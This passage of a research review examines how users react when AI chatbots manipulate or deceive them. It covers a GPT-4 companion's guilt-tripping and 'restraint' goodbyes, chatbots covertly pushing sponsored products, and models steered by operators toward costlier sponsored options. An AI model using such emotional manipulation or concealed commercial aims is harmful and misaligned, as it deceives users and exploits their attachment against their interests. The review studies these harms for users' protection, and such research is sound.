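To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues built a companion called Jessie on GPT-4 and had 1,161 people chat with it for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. Jessie replied with either a plain farewell or one of five tactics (the researchers did not test ignoring the goodbye). A button to end the conversation appeared, and people could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes.

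In a separate experiment, 1,137 people imagined using a fictitious companion app and read one short exchange containing the same manipulative replies. They rated how likely they would be to stop using the app and to complain about it to others.

| Reply to the goodbye | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to stop using (0 to 100) | Intention to complain (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
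| Neutral farewell | 0.23 | 16 | 45.6 | 35.5 |
| Hint of something to miss | 3.60 | 98 | 43.0 | 35.6 |
| Physical restraint | 1.59 | 63 | 73.8 | 67.3 |
| Pressure to answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60.2 | 52.0 |
| Leaving too soon | 0.98 | 43 | 47.9 | 39.2 |
| Chatbot will suffer | 0.93 | 42 | 70.0 | 62.1 |

(The first two columns of figures come from the people who talked to Jessie, and the last two from those who imagined the app.)

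All five tactics kept people in the conversation longer. The most effective was Jessie's remark that it had one more thing to say before the user went. People who read it sent nearly 16 times as many messages as those who got a plain goodbye, though they still sent fewer than four messages and stayed for about a minute and a half.

People did not enjoy much of the extra time they spent chatting. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 conversations in which people answered a manipulative reply. Three-quarters of these people said again that they were leaving. About 43 per cent were polite, 31 per cent were curious and 15 per cent reacted negatively. One person, whom Jessie had just pretended to grab by the arm, offered to talk again "after 8:00 pm EST". Another asked whether the reply was a threat. A company that counted only messages would have recorded both as engaged users.

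Among people who imagined using the app, restraining the user and claiming to suffer raised the stated intention to quit by 28 and 24 points, respectively. Both tactics also made people more likely to say that the company deserved to be sued. Hinting that the user would miss something had no significant effect on quitting or complaining, although it had kept the other group chatting longest.

De Freitas and colleagues suggest that people may not detect such a mild tactic. But participants rated all five tactics, including this one, as more manipulative than the neutral farewell. Some people apparently recognised the manipulation but didn't mind it enough to want to leave.

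As in other vignette studies, the intention scores are weak evidence about whether users leave. Even after the neutral farewell, participants' average intention to stop using the chatbot was 46 out of 100, which suggests that many didn't much care either way. The complaints are slightly stronger evidence. After the experiment with Jessie, one participant posted a screenshot on Reddit, where other participants called the chatbot clingy and possessive, and one compared it to an ex-girlfriend who had threatened suicide.

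Nobody tracked whether the users who received manipulative goodbyes later kept or deleted the app. A user could stay an extra minute to argue with a companion and still delete it a few days later. De Freitas and colleagues note that companion apps combine very long sessions with high churn, the rate at which users leave for good. But churn also includes users who got bored, as people did with the Karotz robot. A company could isolate the effect of manipulation by giving some users plain goodbyes and others manipulative ones, then comparing cancellations three months later.

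### Recommendations that somebody paid for

A chatbot that secretly recommends sponsored products has a concealed objective in the strict sense. AIhub's *you probably wouldnt notice if an ai chatbot slipped ads* (2026), by the researchers behind one such chatbot, gives the example of someone who asks for a diet and exercise plan and gets one that includes a particular calorie-tracking app.

Current models will pursue hidden aims if the companies that deploy them ask. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) describes a test of 23 leading models in which most recommended a sponsored flight that cost about twice as much, after mild encouragement in the operator's instructions.

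In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. When they told the chatbot to promote these, 61.2 per cent of people chose one, compared with 22.4 per cent of those who used the search page. Only 22.3 per cent of the people steered by the chatbot said they had noticed any bias, so most would never have discovered the deception by themselves. The researchers then revealed the sponsorship and let people change their minds.

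After choosing, people could keep the book or swap it for one dollar. Roughly a third kept it. The researchers then explained the experiment, told people which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in each group whose chatbot had tried to persuade them. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which could be due to chance.

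If 35 people in every 100 had kept their book, a drop of 5 means that one in seven of them gave it up. The share could have been higher among people who had been sold a sponsored book. If they made up 61 per cent of those 35, or about 21 people, and only they changed their minds, nearly a quarter of them did. Either way, most people kept their choice after learning that somebody had tried to make it for them.

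They might still not have gone back to the chatbot, since a reader can keep a promising novel and never ask the same adviser for another. The second choice was about the book, and Salvi and colleagues did not measure trust or future use alongside it.

The researchers had warned another group about the promotion from the start, and the chatbot's sponsored books carried a label. The share of this group who kept their book still fell by 5 percentage points after the explanation. Salvi and colleagues suspect that people learned more from the explanation, which presented the study as one about manipulation by AI, than from the label. The explanation may also have encouraged them to disapprove.

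### A label, a warning and a request

In an earlier experiment that did measure trust, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024, *GenAI Advertising*) gave 179 people a chatbot with no advertising, unlabelled advertising or advertising marked as sponsored. With the stronger of the two models used, people rated the chatbot with unlabelled advertising as more credible and helpful than the one without advertising. Some people mistook the product names for references. People given the labelled version trusted the chatbot less and found it more intrusive, although about half of them missed the label.

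Tang and colleagues write that participants found the advertising manipulative once it was disclosed. But participants rated the chatbot before the researchers mentioned advertising, then answered questions about advertising in chatbots, and only then learned the study's real purpose. The finding of lower trust therefore comes from comparing people who had a label with people who did not. It doesn't show how much trust falls when someone who has relied on a chatbot discovers what it was doing.

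Some participants tried to change the chatbot's behaviour. One told it they weren't interested in the shoes it kept mentioning and asked it to get on with the itinerary. More people made such requests than clicked on the label. *Just Ask for a Table* suggests that these requests can work. In tests on ten open models, the best of four short prompts cut sponsored recommendations to about 1/47 of their previous rate, and on two OpenAI models it eliminated them. Users who can get honest advice by rewording their request have less reason to leave, but only those who suspect something will think to try.

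A plainer warning may help more than a label. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), people discussed public policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them less if they had been told so. Of the 497 people who received this warning, 393 remembered it afterwards. Salvi and colleagues had also warned one group that certain products were being promoted, with little effect. Perhaps people are more likely to argue back when they hear that a chatbot is trying to change their minds than when they hear that it is trying to sell them something. The difference could equally lie in the subject, since people care more about their politics than about which free book they get.

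### Threats to leave ChatGPT

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertising in the free and cheapest versions of ChatGPT. According to Forbes India's *OpenAI's ad turn*, the company promised to keep ads separate from the answers and never let them influence what the chatbot said. Advertising that a company announces and keeps separate is not a hidden aim, but the case gives some idea of how far people act on threats to leave.

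In a UK survey from April 2026, reported in ResponseSource's *ChatGPT helps consumers discover new brands*, 63 per cent of people who used AI tools said they would switch to another if they saw advertisements. In an Ipsos survey of 1,085 US adults, reported in Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*, 63 per cent said advertisements would lower their trust in AI search results. A survey of 48 people in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) found that only 4.2 per cent thought advertisements in a chatbot's answers were acceptable.

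Some people had reasons to stay with a chatbot that showed advertisements. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) reports experiments in which people who used a chatbot for free preferred a version with advertising to one with a subscription. OpenAI told Reuters that advertising had not changed its measures of consumer trust, though the company was describing its own data. By September, advertisements were appearing in nearly half of US desktop users' conversations about video games, according to *ChatGPT Ads Appeared In 47% Of Video Gaming Chats, Data Shows* (Southern, 2026).

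None of these figures shows how many people left. Digiday's *As ChatGPT's growth slows, ads look like the next risky move* reports that monthly downloads stayed between 571 and 574 million from September to December 2025, but this was before the advertising began, and downloads measure people arriving. OpenAI holds the records needed to count departures.

At least one user did leave ChatGPT. *Why I Deleted ChatGPT After Three Years*, published in The Algorithmic Bridge, objects that the assistant would now put "someone else's interests before mine", which is close to Danaher's complaint about robots that serve a third party. Its writer expected most users to complain but stay.

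Digiday also describes a survey that is closer to the grandmother's situation. It included 117 ChatGPT users, many of whom had unwillingly shared their conversations for model training. Seventy-one per cent were unhappy about this use of their data, and 40 per cent of those, or about 33 people, immediately switched the setting off. They could then keep using the chatbot without sharing their data for training. The grandmother might have done the same if her robot had had such a setting.

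### Wrong answers and warier users

People who have caught a chatbot giving them false information often keep using it. Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, surveyed 220 people in Britain and the United States who said that ChatGPT had given them deceptive answers. Of these, 54.1 per cent kept using it as before, 38.6 per cent used it less and 7.3 per cent (16 people) stopped.

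These figures probably understate how many people leave. The survey included only people who had used ChatGPT within the past six months, so it missed anyone who had given it up before then. Participants also reported their own behaviour from memory.

Most of the answers users complained about were not deceptive in the sense used here. The most common faults were oversimplified and outdated information. Zhan and colleagues call this "banal" deception, which needs no ulterior motive and works because people readily believe a fluent answer. It resembles the faulty temperature sensor more than a hidden sponsor. One of the 12 people they interviewed, an engineer, said ChatGPT had not lied to him and attributed its mistakes to incompetence. The survey is therefore weak evidence of what users would do about a chatbot that had been working for an advertiser.

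The interviews also show that caution and trust can grow together. Eight people used ChatGPT less for the kind of task it had got wrong, and one went back to Google. Four said that their trust had fallen. But three said they trusted it more as they learned what it was good for, and two of them, including the engineer, were among the eight who had cut down. In usage records, these two would have appeared to be gradually leaving, even though a questionnaire would have shown their trust rising.

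### When the user is attached

None of these chatbot users had much of a relationship to lose. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) examined deception and attachment together, using a physical robot. Over four weeks, fourteen people aged 61 to 90 from two retirement villages completed eight short sessions in which a Pepper robot told them about the Seven Wonders of the World. For ten of them, the robot showed emotion in half of the sessions, speaking faster and in a higher voice when it was supposed to be happy and lowering its head when it was supposed to be sad.

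At the end, the researchers told participants that a robot deceives people emotionally if it displays emotions that may give them a wrong idea of what it can do, then asked whether Pepper had done so. Three people (21 per cent) said yes. All three had seen the emotional version and had medium or high scores on a questionnaire about attachment to the robot. They thought the deception acceptable because Pepper would otherwise have been too much like a machine and unpleasant to deal with. Most of the others said they had thought of Pepper as a machine all along.

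Three people are too few to establish a link between attachment and noticing deception. Of the ten who had seen the emotional version, seven had medium or high attachment scores, so three people picked at random from the ten would all have medium or high scores 29 per cent of the time. The three also included both highly attached people, which is a little more striking because it would happen by chance about 7 per cent of the time.

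Three people are enough to show that someone can call a robot deceptive and remain fond of it. But Pepper's deception was very mild, since it only pretended to be cheerful or sad about ancient monuments and didn't pass anything on to anyone. Nine of the 14 participants said they would like to use it every day, but nobody had the chance to keep it or give it up.

The best evidence that attachment can make discovering a deception more painful comes from other kinds of loss. De Freitas and colleagues report that users described something like grief when Replika removed a feature for erotic role-play. Babel and colleagues mention people who mourned the loss of robot dogs. Their grief gives some idea of how painful it could be for an attached user to learn that a companion was not what it seemed, although neither group was reacting to a deception.

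Attachment also seems to make leaving harder, as with the families who kept a retired robot, although the evidence is indirect. Of the people who wrote back after Jessie claimed to exist solely for them, 54 per cent were polite, and one reassured it that it had been "more than enough". They had known Jessie for only 15 minutes, so this was probably good manners rather than attachment. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, hinting that they would miss something kept them from leaving just as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

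De Freitas and colleagues found no evidence that guilt kept people talking to Jessie. They had expected this after a single short conversation, and think guilt might work better on people with a closer bond. Nobody has yet tested that on users who have had a companion for months. Replika users grieved when the company changed a companion they loved. Their grief suggests why long-term users might stay even after discovering a deception, since deleting the companion would mean bringing that loss on themselves.
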